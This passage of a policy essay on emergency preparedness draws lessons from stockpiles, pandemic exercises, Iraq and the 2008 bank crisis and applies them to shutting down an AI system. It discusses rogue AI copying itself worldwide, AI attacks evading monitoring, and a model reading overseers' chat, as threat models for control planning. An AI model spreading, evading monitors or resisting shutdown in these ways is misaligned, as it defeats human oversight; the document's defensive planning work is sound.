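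Anthrax vaccine had the opposite problem, because for years Emergent BioSolutions was the only company with a licensed one in the United States. With no other seller, the government couldn't bargain hard. The *New York Times* found in 2021 that the company's vaccine had taken up nearly half of the Stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade. Masks had to be bought from what was left, along with everything else.

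Supplies also expire. If a reserve holds S items that each last L years, its managers must replace S / L of them every year. N95 masks typically last about five years, so a stock of 3.5 billion would need 700 million new masks a year. At an illustrative 75 cents each, those would cost $525 million, nearly the whole budget. A full reserve was therefore never realistic, but there were cheaper ways to prepare. Hospitals could have used the oldest masks day to day while the government bought new ones, or the government could have paid factories to keep spare capacity.

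Someone also has to keep track of what a stockpile holds. The Department of Homeland Security had a separate stockpile of 16 million surgical masks but little idea how many it needed, and it was also storing 4,184 bottles of expired hand sanitizer (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Homeland Security’s pandemic stockpile a mess* (2014)). The expert group that advised the Strategic National Stockpile didn't meet from 2018 to 2020 because of a reorganization, so the managers kept basing purchases on a 2016 review. In 2020 and 2021, the health department committed $6.1 billion in COVID-19 relief money to supplies for the Stockpile, more than it had spent from regular funds in seven years.

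### The ventilator that came too late

The US government's 2005 pandemic plan estimated that 64,875 patients would need a ventilator in a moderate pandemic and 742,500 in a severe one. In early 2020 the Strategic National Stockpile had roughly 16,600 ready to use. Hospitals owned tens of thousands more, but patients with other illnesses were already using many of them.

Officials had seen this gap long before and tried to close it. They wanted a simple, portable ventilator for under $3,000, when hospital models often cost more than $10,000. In 2010 the health department gave Newport Medical Instruments, a small California company, a contract worth about $6 million and hoped to buy up to 40,000 machines. Newport delivered prototypes the next year. In 2012 a much larger manufacturer, Covidien, bought Newport. In 2014 Covidien asked to end the contract because the project wasn't profitable enough.

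The *New York Times* reconstructed this history in March 2020. Some officials and rival executives suspected that Covidien had wanted to protect sales of its more expensive ventilators. Medtronic, which had since bought Covidien, replied that Newport's design could not have met the government's requirements at that price.

The department started again with Philips in 2014. Regulators cleared the new ventilator in July 2019, and in December the department ordered 10,000 at $3,280 each, with deliveries scheduled until 2022. None had arrived when the pandemic began. In April 2020 the department agreed to pay Philips about $15,000 each for 43,000 of a closely related model.

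Most American hospitals got through 2020 without running out of ventilators, but nobody could have counted on that in March. The department's main mistake was to depend on one company's continued interest. If two companies each had an independent 60% chance of finishing a design, hiring both would have raised the chance of getting at least one design to 84%. At Newport's price, the second contract would have cost less than one day of the Stockpile's needs in a pandemic.

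### How military planners check for this

Military staffs test whether a plan is feasible, meaning it can succeed with the time, space and resources available. They list every unit and load, where it must go and by what date. US Transportation Command then compares the list with the ships, aircraft and ports it can use.

Suppose a plan needs 30,000 tons of supplies ashore by the end of day 20. The first ship can arrive at the end of day 10, and the port can unload 2,000 tons a day. Only 20,000 tons will be ashore in time, and more ships won't help, because the port is the bottleneck. The planners can store 10,000 tons nearby in advance, use a second port, or accept a later date. If none of these is possible, they have to plan for a smaller operation.

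Before the Second World War, American planners in the Philippines knew they couldn't defend all the islands against Japan, so they planned to hold the area around Manila Bay, with enough supplies on the Bataan peninsula for 43,000 troops for 180 days. In 1941 General Douglas MacArthur persuaded Washington to approve a defense of all the islands, although many of the troops and weapons for it hadn't arrived. The Army placed its supplies to suit the new plan.

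Japan landed its main forces in December, and MacArthur went back to the old plan within days. In *The Fall of the Philippines* (1953), the Army's official history, Louis Morton reports that Bataan then had about 30 days of field rations for 100,000 people. That is about 3 million daily rations, and the old plan called for 7.7 million. The troops went on half rations in January and surrendered on April 9. More food would probably only have delayed the surrender, since no relief fleet was coming, but hunger and disease had badly weakened the defenders.

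A feasibility check also depends on accurate figures. When Transportation Command tested its reserve cargo fleet in September 2019 by activating ships without notice, it calculated a success rate of about 41%, against a goal of 85%. A planner who assumed every listed ship could sail would have approved plans the fleet couldn't carry out.

### What an AI shutdown needs

A large AI system runs on many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. To suspend one or shut it down, a developer or government needs at least the following:

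- An inventory of every running copy and the computers it uses. AI now runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* points out that "you'd have to find all of it" first. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments also track computing resources.
- Access to those computers. A developer that rents them needs an agreement with each cloud company on who can order a stop and how quickly it will happen.
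- Logs of what the model did, kept where the model can't change them. Staff can't rely on live alerts alone. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each, and according to Axios, the monitoring caught 8 of them every time and half of them never.
- Staff who can act at night, with the right permissions already on their accounts.
- Legal authority. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu notes that no current rule requires American developers to keep a working way to intervene. Contracts with customers must also allow an interruption.
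- Substitutes for services that depend on the model. Without them, a shutdown could stop work at a hospital or a bank overnight.

Few organizations seem to have all this. The security company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organizations had no tested way to stop an active AI agent, more than the 60% it had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but the finding is plausible because most companies have never needed to stop an agent.

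Substitute models could run short, as masks did. Another executive told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few leading models. If one model stops, its customers will all turn to the remaining developers at once, and those developers may not have enough computing capacity. A customer can rely on a substitute only if someone has reserved that capacity or the customer can work without AI for a while.

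Downloadable models are even harder to withdraw, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer can remove the official download and warn people, but it should decide before publication whether the model is too dangerous to lose control of.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, compares automatic shutdowns to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading in a crash, and argues that if the shutdown mechanism breaks, it should leave the AI system disconnected. This is the safer default for a developer's own experiments, but for a model that helps run a water plant, it is safe only if the plant has a substitute for the model.

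### If the model has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice against an AI system that had already copied itself around the world. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. This might not disable the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for an attack. The second is to shut down the internet, which would disrupt essential services and probably leave some connections working. The third is to release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers. Nobody has built such programs for this purpose, and they might get out of control themselves.

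Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that governments should put prevention first and coordinate before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, and expects these to be better options when officials know which computers to target. His paper therefore strongly supports acting early, while an inventory of copies is still short enough to be useful.

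*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which rogue AI agents attack computers worldwide. Many participants, too, thought current capabilities would be insufficient. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, a detailed response plan, and more resilient infrastructure.

### What to buy first

Some researchers would put making infrastructure resilient ahead of building tools specifically for AI emergencies. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know people will still have food, medicine and power. Resilience also doesn't require anyone to slow AI development, so it should be easier to agree on. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise wants resilience at the center of national AI strategy. Backup power, water and communications help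 in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, so the money isn't wasted if an AI emergency never comes.

This is a good argument for a government with a large budget, but it doesn't show what to buy first. Suppose $1 billion of backup power and water would avoid $10 billion of damage in a long blackout, and the chance of such a blackout from any cause in the next decade is 15%. The expected saving is $1.5 billion. Now suppose $5 million would pay for an inventory of AI systems and emergency contacts, which would avoid $2 billion of damage in an AI emergency, and the chance of that emergency is 1%. The expected saving is only $20 million, but that is $4 for each dollar spent, compared with $1.50 for the backup systems.

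With these invented figures, resilience is worth far more in total, but the inventory should come first if money is short. Backup power also can't stop a model that is attacking other computers. It makes sense to start with cheap items that the plan can't work without, such as emergency contacts. This fits the high ranking that Mengesha and colleagues gave to coordination. After that, planners should look for anything that takes months to obtain or that everyone else will want on the same day.

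### The developer's capability check

The hypothetical developer's new plan owner asks the engineers how long each step of a suspension takes and how much of each resource the company has.

| What the plan needs | Required | Available now | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **List of running copies** | Every copy | 212 on the list, 231 on the cloud bills | Compare the two every day |
| **Access to computers** | Everything stopped within 60 minutes | 25 minutes for the company's own computers, 115 for rented ones | Agree on an emergency line with the cloud company |
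| **Logs** | 90 days | 14 days | Buy separate storage |
| **Engineers who can suspend the model** | Two at any hour | Two by day, one at night | Train three more |
| **People to approve outside tool actions in Stage 1** | 25 hours of work a day | 18 hours, enough for 216 of 300 tasks | Train three more |
| **Right to interrupt service** | All 60 large contracts | 46 contracts | Finish the negotiations |
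| **Substitute for tool tasks** | 2,000 a day | 800 a day on an older model | Rent more computers |

The 19 missing copies turn out to be old experiments that nobody had switched off. The 115-minute suspension is a bigger problem, because the staff have been telling the board that it takes an hour. Most of the delay comes from the cloud company, which needs 90 minutes to confirm that a request is genuine.

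One engineer suggests making the model's permission to use tools expire every 15 minutes unless the company's own servers renew it. An engineer on duty could then stop all tool use within 20 minutes without waiting for the cloud company, allowing five minutes to answer the call and up to 15 for the permission to expire. Stopping training and testing on rented computers would still take 115 minutes. The plan's owner changes the promised times to 30 minutes for tools and two hours for everything else, until the cloud company agrees to something faster.

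All the repairs would cost $900,000, and the plan has $400,000 left this year. The owner pays for everything except the extra computers for the older model, which would cost $500,000. Hospitals and a water company account for 120 of the 2,000 daily tool tasks, so they get the older model first. The sales team has to tell the other customers that up to 1,200 tasks a day will stop during a suspension.

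## Exercising the plan and acting on the findings

Engineers' estimates of how long each step takes are a good start, but they may be wrong, so people also have to practice the plan. The cheapest way is a tabletop exercise, in which decision-makers talk through a scenario without moving real resources. It can reveal that two departments are each waiting for the other to act, or that nobody knows who can sign an order. In a command post exercise, people work from their usual offices and send each other real messages, so the organizers also learn how long information takes to arrive. A live drill uses the actual equipment, as Transportation Command did in an unannounced test of its cargo fleet. The test showed how few of the ships were ready, which no discussion would have revealed.

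An exercise can't show how people will behave when the stakes are real. Players may order a shutdown within minutes because they know no customer will lose money. The designers also choose the scenario, so they are unlikely to discover a danger they left out.

A single pass is also weak evidence that a control works. A control that works only half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test but only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row, so cheap drills are worth repeating. An exercise for a thousand people is too expensive to repeat often, so it is better used to find problems than to prove readiness.

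### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency organizations spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic in its seventh week and near its peak. In the scenario, up to half the population would fall ill, and 200,000 to 400,000 people would die.

The organizers concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need for more social care capacity. Hallett's *Module 1* report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) found that 14 of the 22 were still incomplete across the UK in June 2020, more than three and a half years later. Scotland had done better, with eight incomplete when COVID-19 arrived.

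Months later, in February 2017, ministers discussed pandemic influenza, but the minutes don't mention the conclusion that the country's plans were inadequate. The ministers did ask officials to consider keeping nonessential workers at home, to plan for several kinds of pandemic and to look at more radical ways to control a virus. The new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three requests out of its work plan.

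The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017, Katharine Hammond warned that the health department was not committing enough people, and preparations for a no-deal Brexit later took many of the board's staff. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without the Brexit work. Health Secretary Matt Hancock was reassured that a board existed to deal with the findings, but someone should have told him how many of the 22 it had finished dealing with.

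Few outsiders could ask about the findings of Exercise Cygnus. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part. The association that represents English councils did not obtain the report until 2020, after another organization went to court. The government published it on October 20 of that year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* (2021).

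Cygnus was still worth holding, because officials afterward drafted emergency legislation that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020 and improved plans for managing excess deaths. Fully implementing its other lessons would probably have helped care homes and hospitals most. It would have done less to contain the virus, because the exercise started near the peak of its simulated pandemic, too late for participants to practice stopping the spread.

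### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran its own influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, travelers carried a new virus from China to the United States, where 110 million people fell ill and 586,000 died.

During the exercise, federal agencies disagreed about whether the health department or the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) should lead, and states didn't know how to request supplies because there was no standard procedure. The organizers also found that the country couldn't make enough protective equipment and that the health department lacked the money for a response on that scale.

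Much the same happened a few months later. In March 2020 the White House moved the lead in coordinating the COVID-19 response from the health department to FEMA, while states competed with each other for masks. The *New York Times* revealed the exercise's draft report that month. When its reporters asked what the government had done about the findings, officials mentioned a September 2019 order on influenza vaccines and a request for more pandemic funding.

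A direct comparison with Cygnus would be unfair, because the British government had more than three years to act, while the Americans had about five months between the main part of the exercise and the first US case of COVID-19. Nobody could have built enough mask factories in that time, but it was long enough to agree on who would lead and to write a standard request form. These simple fixes should have started the week after the exercise, without waiting for a final report in January.

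### Proud Prophet

American leaders may have learned more from Proud Prophet, a war game that produced no public list of findings. The National Defense University in Washington hosted the two-week game in June 1983, and it simulated a war with the Soviet Union using actual US war plans.

Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part, gives the best-known account in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). He writes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the top decisions by telephone. When the American side used a few nuclear weapons to show resolve, the Soviet side treated them as an attack and hit back harder. The game ended in a nuclear war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. According to Bracken, US leaders then gave up several ideas about limited nuclear war.

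The Defense Department has released its report on the game only with heavy redactions. The game's existence and general purpose are well documented, but claims about its influence rest mostly on participants' memories.

Any change of mind may have had other causes. President Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In October 1983 he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him greatly depressed. Limited options also stayed in the war plans. The game may well have changed how Weinberger and Vessey thought, but it did not fix the plans, as Franklin Miller's team discovered in 1989.

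The best feature of the Proud Prophet war game was that the people who would make the real decisions seem to have played themselves. Busy leaders often send a deputy, who learns what the leader needed to know. The game's outcome is weaker evidence about how a nuclear war would unfold, since different players might have stopped escalating sooner.

### Exercise Pegasus

The UK's latest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, corrected several faults in Cygnus. On three days in September and October 2025, participants dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus used a disease other than influenza and gave participants a chance to stop it. Every government department took part, and the Scottish government planned to use the exercise to test a new plan for social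 care, according to its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) update.

Officials planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. The full report they promised for winter 2026 had not appeared by early December. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* claims that early findings directly informed the March 2026 strategy. The strategy's planned actions include new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of testing chemicals, and a draft law covering many kinds of pandemic.

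These measures are sensible, and several address known failures from COVID-19, so officials could have chosen them without Pegasus. Until the full report appears, nobody outside the government can compare the findings with the actions or count how many are still open.

### Do better-prepared countries do better?

COVID-19 also let researchers check whether preparedness scores predict results. The best-known score is the Global Health Security Index, which NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published in October 2019. It rates 195 countries on capacities such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both went on to have many COVID-19 deaths.

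Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries in *The Lancet*, using data up to September 2021. They found no meaningful link between the main preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government might have prevented 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust between people might have prevented 40%. These figures are speculative because countries with high trust also differ from others in many other ways.

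Comparing countries is difficult because older populations are more vulnerable. Suppose a virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. If 100,000 people catch it in a country where 20% of them are over 65, then 1,080 die. In a younger country, where only 5% of them are over 65, the same number of infections causes 345 deaths. If the older country halves its infections through good preparation, it still has 540 deaths. If the younger country records only a third of its deaths, its official figure is 115.

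Sofija Markovic and colleagues (2022) argued in *Scientific Reports* that problems like these largely explain why countries with high scores seemed to do worse. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, then adjusted for age and used excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) to include those that countries had failed to record. They found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, although the United States was still an outlier.

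This doesn't simply overturn the *Lancet* result, because Bollyky's team had also adjusted for age. Bollyky's team studied infections and the risk of death after infection, while Ledesma's team studied excess deaths. Both teams relied on estimates for countries with poor records. Several people on Ledesma's team had helped produce the index, which gave them an interest in defending it, though their adjustments were reasonable.

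Pandemic preparedness scores probably measure something useful, but they are a poor guide to how any one country will perform, because a country can have excellent laboratories and leaders who ignore them. Rating AI developers by their published plans is likely to have the same problem. It would be better to rate them by how they did in their last unannounced drill.

### Rehearsals for AI emergencies

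RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are among the most detailed public rehearsals for an AI emergency. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players act as the president's senior national security advisers and have two hours to recommend a response.

In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players have to consider who did it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started to take over factories.

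Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

The players' biggest problem was that the right response depended on who the attacker was. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense either way, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered.

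They wanted fast analysis, resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place beforehand. Most of the people who could analyze a rogue model work for AI companies, so the government might need to partner with those companies. The infrastructure would have to include secure communications because, as one group pointed out, a rogue AI might control the ordinary telephone and internet networks. The plan would have to cover how to find, track and shut down compromised machines, including robots.

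These requests are plausible, but an exercise like this can't show that the capabilities would work. The organizers wrote a scenario in which the AI had already spread almost everywhere, so the players' feeling of helplessness isn't surprising. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players these capabilities and see how they use them, which would be a better test, especially if other groups faced the same scenario without them.

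AI companies are also rehearsing, though partly for the political reaction to a catastrophe. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through that reaction. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, but its spokesperson said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

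According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that might follow. Some of this is useful, since two of RAND's groups wanted a plan for talking to the public, and legislators will make better decisions if they understand the technology before an emergency. But a company can do well in this kind of rehearsal without being able to stop its own model. The companies may also hold technical drills, and if so, they should publish the results.

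### How to close a finding

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry complained that exercise reports "became an end in themselves". A government or company can avoid this by giving every finding four things:

1. **An owner.** One named person needs the authority and the money to make the repair. A finding that "agencies should improve coordination" belongs to nobody.
2. **A date.** This should depend on how long the repair takes and how soon the emergency might come. If the owner misses the date, someone senior should either provide more help or accept the risk in writing.
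3. **A retest without notice.** The owner can report that a repair is finished, but the finding stays open until the repair works in a drill that the people involved didn't expect.
4. **A published count of what remains open.** The count should include the number of serious findings and the age of the oldest one. Otherwise an organization can close 20 easy findings and ignore the two that matter.

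Large exercises can't be a surprise. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025) records that the British government had to confirm the dates of Pegasus in advance because thousands of people had to be available. The retests should therefore be small enough to run unannounced. Someone who knows about the drill must also be able to stop it if a real emergency occurs.

Publishing the findings could give attackers a list of weaknesses and lead managers to design easier exercises to avoid embarrassment. The organization can address the first risk by publishing only the number of weaknesses and keeping the details private. It can address the second by letting outsiders challenge the exercise design, as the Inquiry recommended for pandemic exercises.

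The UK Government (2025) has published updates on the Inquiry's individual recommendations, which is a good model. In June 2025 it marked one as closed, although that recommendation calls for a public report on preparedness at least every three years and so requires continuing work. Recurring duties like this should have a next due date even after they are marked complete.

### The developer's exercise schedule

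The hypothetical developer has promised its board that it can stop the model's tools within 30 minutes and everything else within two hours. Nobody has tested either claim, so the plan owner schedules exercises to do so.

| Exercise | How often | Notice | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call the deciders** | Monthly | None | Someone who can order a suspension answers within 30 minutes |
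| **Stop the tools on a test copy** | Monthly, at a random hour | None for the engineer on duty | Tool use ends within 30 minutes |
| **Stop work on rented computers** | Every three months | The cloud company knows the week but not the hour | Training and testing end within two hours |
| **Tabletop on one branch or stage** | Every six months | Players know the date but not the scenario | The right person decides before the deadline and writes down the estimated chance of danger |
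| **Suspend the live model** | Yearly | Customers know the date, and the engineers know only the month | The suspension meets both time limits, and the hospitals and water company keep working on the older model |

The first drill is at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The engineer answers within five minutes but needs another 24 to get into the system because she left her security key at the office. The tool permission takes another 15 minutes to expire, so the tools stop after 44 minutes, well over the limit. The head of security gets two weeks to provide spare keys. In the retest, a different engineer finishes in 18 minutes.

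The first tabletop exercise covers Branch A, in which a copy of the model may be running elsewhere. The chief executive has to attend in person. Halfway through, someone notices that the players are coordinating the response in the company's chat system, which the model can read. The players also discover that the cloud company's night staff don't know about the agreed emergency line.

The owner adds these findings to the register that already holds five older pieces of unfinished work. Of the eight items, only the one about the security keys has passed a retest, so seven remain open. The company publishes that number and gives the details to the board. The communications team would prefer to wait until the number is lower, but the chief executive thinks that could take a long time.

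## Putting the plan into effect and ending it

Leaders can fail to use even a carefully studied plan when the emergency arrives. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, U.S. officials had twice examined what might happen after Saddam Hussein fell, but the people running the war made little use of either effort.

### Two studies of postwar Iraq

After American air raids on Iraq in December 1998, General Anthony Zinni, who led US forces in the Middle East, realized that he had a plan to defeat Saddam's army but none to rebuild the country. In June 1999 his headquarters, US Central Command, gathered more than 70 people from the military, the State Department, the CIA and the National Security Council to discuss a draft plan called Desert Crossing, according to the Hoover Institution.

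According to *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006), the participants warned that rival groups might fight for power and that the country might split along religious or ethnic lines. They also warned that a new government that looked weak or dependent on foreigners might fail even if troops kept order. Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops and civilian offices in all 18 provinces. He asked several civilian agencies to take on parts of the reconstruction, but by his account they weren't interested.

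Zinni retired in 2000. When war looked likely, he called his old headquarters and told them to revisit Desert Crossing. He says they replied, "What's that? Never heard of it." Victor Renuart, an Air Force general, says planners did consider its conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armored divisions, while the planners wanted one with some light infantry. Both men may be right, since the person who answered Zinni's call may not have been one of the planners.

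The State Department's Future of Iraq Project was larger. Thomas Warrick, a department official, recruited Iraqi exiles ranging from monarchists to communists, and they first met in April 2002. Farsetta reports that the department formed 17 working groups, 14 of which met. Their study filled 13 volumes. *New State Department Releases on the "Future of Iraq" Project* (Hassen, 2006) introduces it.

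In January 2003 President Bush put the Pentagon in charge of postwar Iraq. Jay Garner, the retired general who was to run the country at first, has said Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered him to drop Warrick from his team. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) reported that the Pentagon seemed to be counting on one exile leader, Ahmed Chalabi, to manage a smooth handover. Rumsfeld approved about 160,000 troops, and looters stripped Baghdad's ministries within days of the city's fall.

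Defenders of the Pentagon reply that these were studies, not plans that anyone could carry out. They are largely right. A battalion can't learn from thirteen volumes of proposals which building to guard on which day. The US inspector general for Iraq reconstruction later called the State Department's project the most rigorous assessment the government made before the war, but agreed that it was not an operational plan. Using the studies might not have saved Iraq, because the Desert Crossing participants expected serious problems even with 400,000 troops.

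But the reply doesn't explain why nobody turned the studies into a plan, even though Zinni had asked other agencies to help him do so. The Pentagon could also have kept its smaller force and prepared for a breakdown of order. Instead, in April 2003, it canceled the deployment of a division that was due to follow the invasion force.

### Taiwan and South Korea in early 2020

Taiwan and South Korea had each handled an earlier coronavirus outbreak badly and then changed their laws. When COVID-19 appeared, both governments used the new powers within weeks.

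| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier outbreak** | SARS in 2003, with 346 cases and 37 deaths | MERS in 2015, with 186 cases and 38 deaths |
| **Power prepared afterward** | The health ministry can set up a command center with the cabinet's approval | Regulators can approve unlicensed tests for a limited time |
| **First action** | December 31, 2019: officials start checking passengers on flights from Wuhan | January 3, 2020: a laboratory task force decides how to test suspected cases |
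| **First confirmed case** | January 21 | January 20 |
| **Power used** | January 20: the command center opens | February 4: regulators approve the first commercial test |
| **Early result** | 22 cases by February 18, five of them infected locally | About 20,000 tests a day by March 9 |

During SARS, Taiwan had no way to coordinate its agencies. According to Taiwan CDC's *The National Health Command Center* (2020), an amended law lets the center's commander supervise central and local government agencies, state companies and private organizations in epidemic work. A permanent facility for this coordination opened in January 2005.

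Taiwan opened its command center a day before confirming its first case. It did so because the virus was clearly spreading within communities in China and travelers from Wuhan had carried it to Thailand, Japan and South Korea (Taiwan CDC, 2020). The center began at the lowest of three levels, under the head of the disease control agency. Three days later it moved up a level, and the health minister took over. Legislators didn't pass a special COVID-19 law until February 25, but the older law let officials act in the five weeks before that.

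South Korea's main problem during MERS was testing. No approved test existed, and officials lost time working out which research products hospitals could safely use. The government then added an emergency approval rule to its Medical Device Act and first used it in 2016, against Zika. Getting private laboratories ready took about 60 days for Zika and about 10 days in 2020.

The national disease control agency also benefited from a rehearsal, a tabletop exercise on an unknown disease held on December 17, 2019. Kim, Kang and colleagues report in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* that the participants saw the need for a test that could detect any coronavirus, including new ones. The agency had one ready in early January and used it to identify the country's first case.

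On January 27, when South Korea had only four confirmed cases, health officials called more than 20 companies to a conference room in Seoul's train station and promised swift approval for a working test, according to The Star's *How Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020). The government published its own testing method two days later. Approval came seven days after the first application, according to *EUA(Emergency Use Authorization) Process for COVID-19 in Korea* (2020) by MFDS, the ministry that approves tests. Private hospitals were therefore already testing when a large outbreak began in Daegu in mid-February.

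Officials wrote much of this history themselves. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) praises the early response, and Jih-Haw Chou, who co-wrote it, was the command center's first commander. Taiwan had other advantages, such as a national health insurance database that could flag a patient's travel history. Both countries had large waves of infection in 2022, but by then most people had been vaccinated.

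### The Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo

The US Treasury had no such law when it began planning for a banking collapse. Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff for ideas in February 2008, and the work became urgent when the investment bank Bear Stearns failed in March. Two of his advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo called "Break the Glass", after fire alarms kept behind glass. In April they and Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

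The memo listed four options. The government could buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. Paulson preferred to buy $500 billion of assets, because he strongly disliked government ownership of banks. All four options needed Congress's approval, and Swagel (2009) recalls that there was no prospect of getting it while the economy was still growing.

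On September 18, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on September 29, and US shares lost more than $1 trillion in value that day. The House passed a revised bill on October 3. On October 14 the Treasury announced that it would instead put $250 billion directly into banks.

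Jester, Nason and Norton (2018) worked on the switch from buying mortgage assets to investing in banks, and they explain it in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*. There were more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and even test auctions would probably have had to wait until December. A dollar invested in a bank could also support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar of assets. They had doubted the asset plan from the start, so they wanted the law to give the Treasury broad authority. The final law let the Treasury secretary buy any financial instrument if he considered the purchase necessary for market stability and had consulted the Federal Reserve's chairman.

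Like the Iraq studies, the memo was not ready to carry out. Officials designed the bank investments in the ten days after the law passed. But Paulson and his staff already knew the alternatives, which probably helped them drop the option he preferred so quickly. This weakens the argument in the Pentagon's defense, because leaders who want to use an unfinished study can build on it.

### What separates the cases

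| | Iraq studies | Taiwan | South Korea | Treasury memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recent experience of the same harm** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, Bear Stearns |
| **Authors still in office** | Zinni had retired, and Rumsfeld kept Warrick out | Some | Yes | Yes |
| **Powers already in law** | Yes, for the military | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Cheap first step** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Leaders took part in planning** | No | Some | Yes, those who ran testing | Yes |

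Keeping the people who wrote the plan in office and involving leaders seem to matter most. In Taiwan, for instance, Vice President Chen Chien-jen had been health minister during SARS. Legal powers and an easy first step make action faster, but the Treasury used its memo without either. Recent experience is not enough by itself. Canada let its outbreak alerts lapse even though SARS had killed 44 people there, and US officials neglected the 2016 pandemic playbook despite Ebola.

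However, these are only four cases, and anyone choosing them already knows how they ended. A feature that has nothing to do with success but is present in half of all cases has a one in 16 chance of appearing in all three successes and being absent from the failure. With five such independent features, the chance that at least one fits by luck is about 28%. Several of the table's entries are also debatable. The two features that fit best are easy to arrange, though, so an organization can reasonably adopt them without stronger evidence.

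### Why leaders wait

Leaders often delay starting a fallback plan because the main plan might still work. In the spring of 2008, the fall in house prices seemed to be slowing and tax rebates were reaching households, so Treasury officials reasonably expected growth to pick up in 2009. But a series of short delays can add up. If losses grow by 10% a week, eight one-week delays more than double them.

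Fear of blame can also make people dispute good evidence. In July 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed trillions of dollars of American mortgages, described them as adequately capitalized. In August, a Morgan Stanley team examined their books for the Treasury and concluded that both were deeply insolvent. Swagel recalls that it still took some time to persuade the regulator's examiners, because they found it hard to admit that companies they had long supervised had gone so wrong. The government took control of both companies on September 7.

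Sometimes leaders fear that the announcement itself will do damage. Treasury officials worried that if they asked Congress for emergency powers and didn't get them, the refusal might start the collapse they were trying to prevent. The drop in share prices on September 29 suggests this fear was justified. But waiting until everyone could see the crisis meant asking at a very bad time. Officials who can act under an existing law don't have this problem.

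### The first hours

A short procedure can't make a reluctant leader act, but it can make delay a visible choice. It has four steps:

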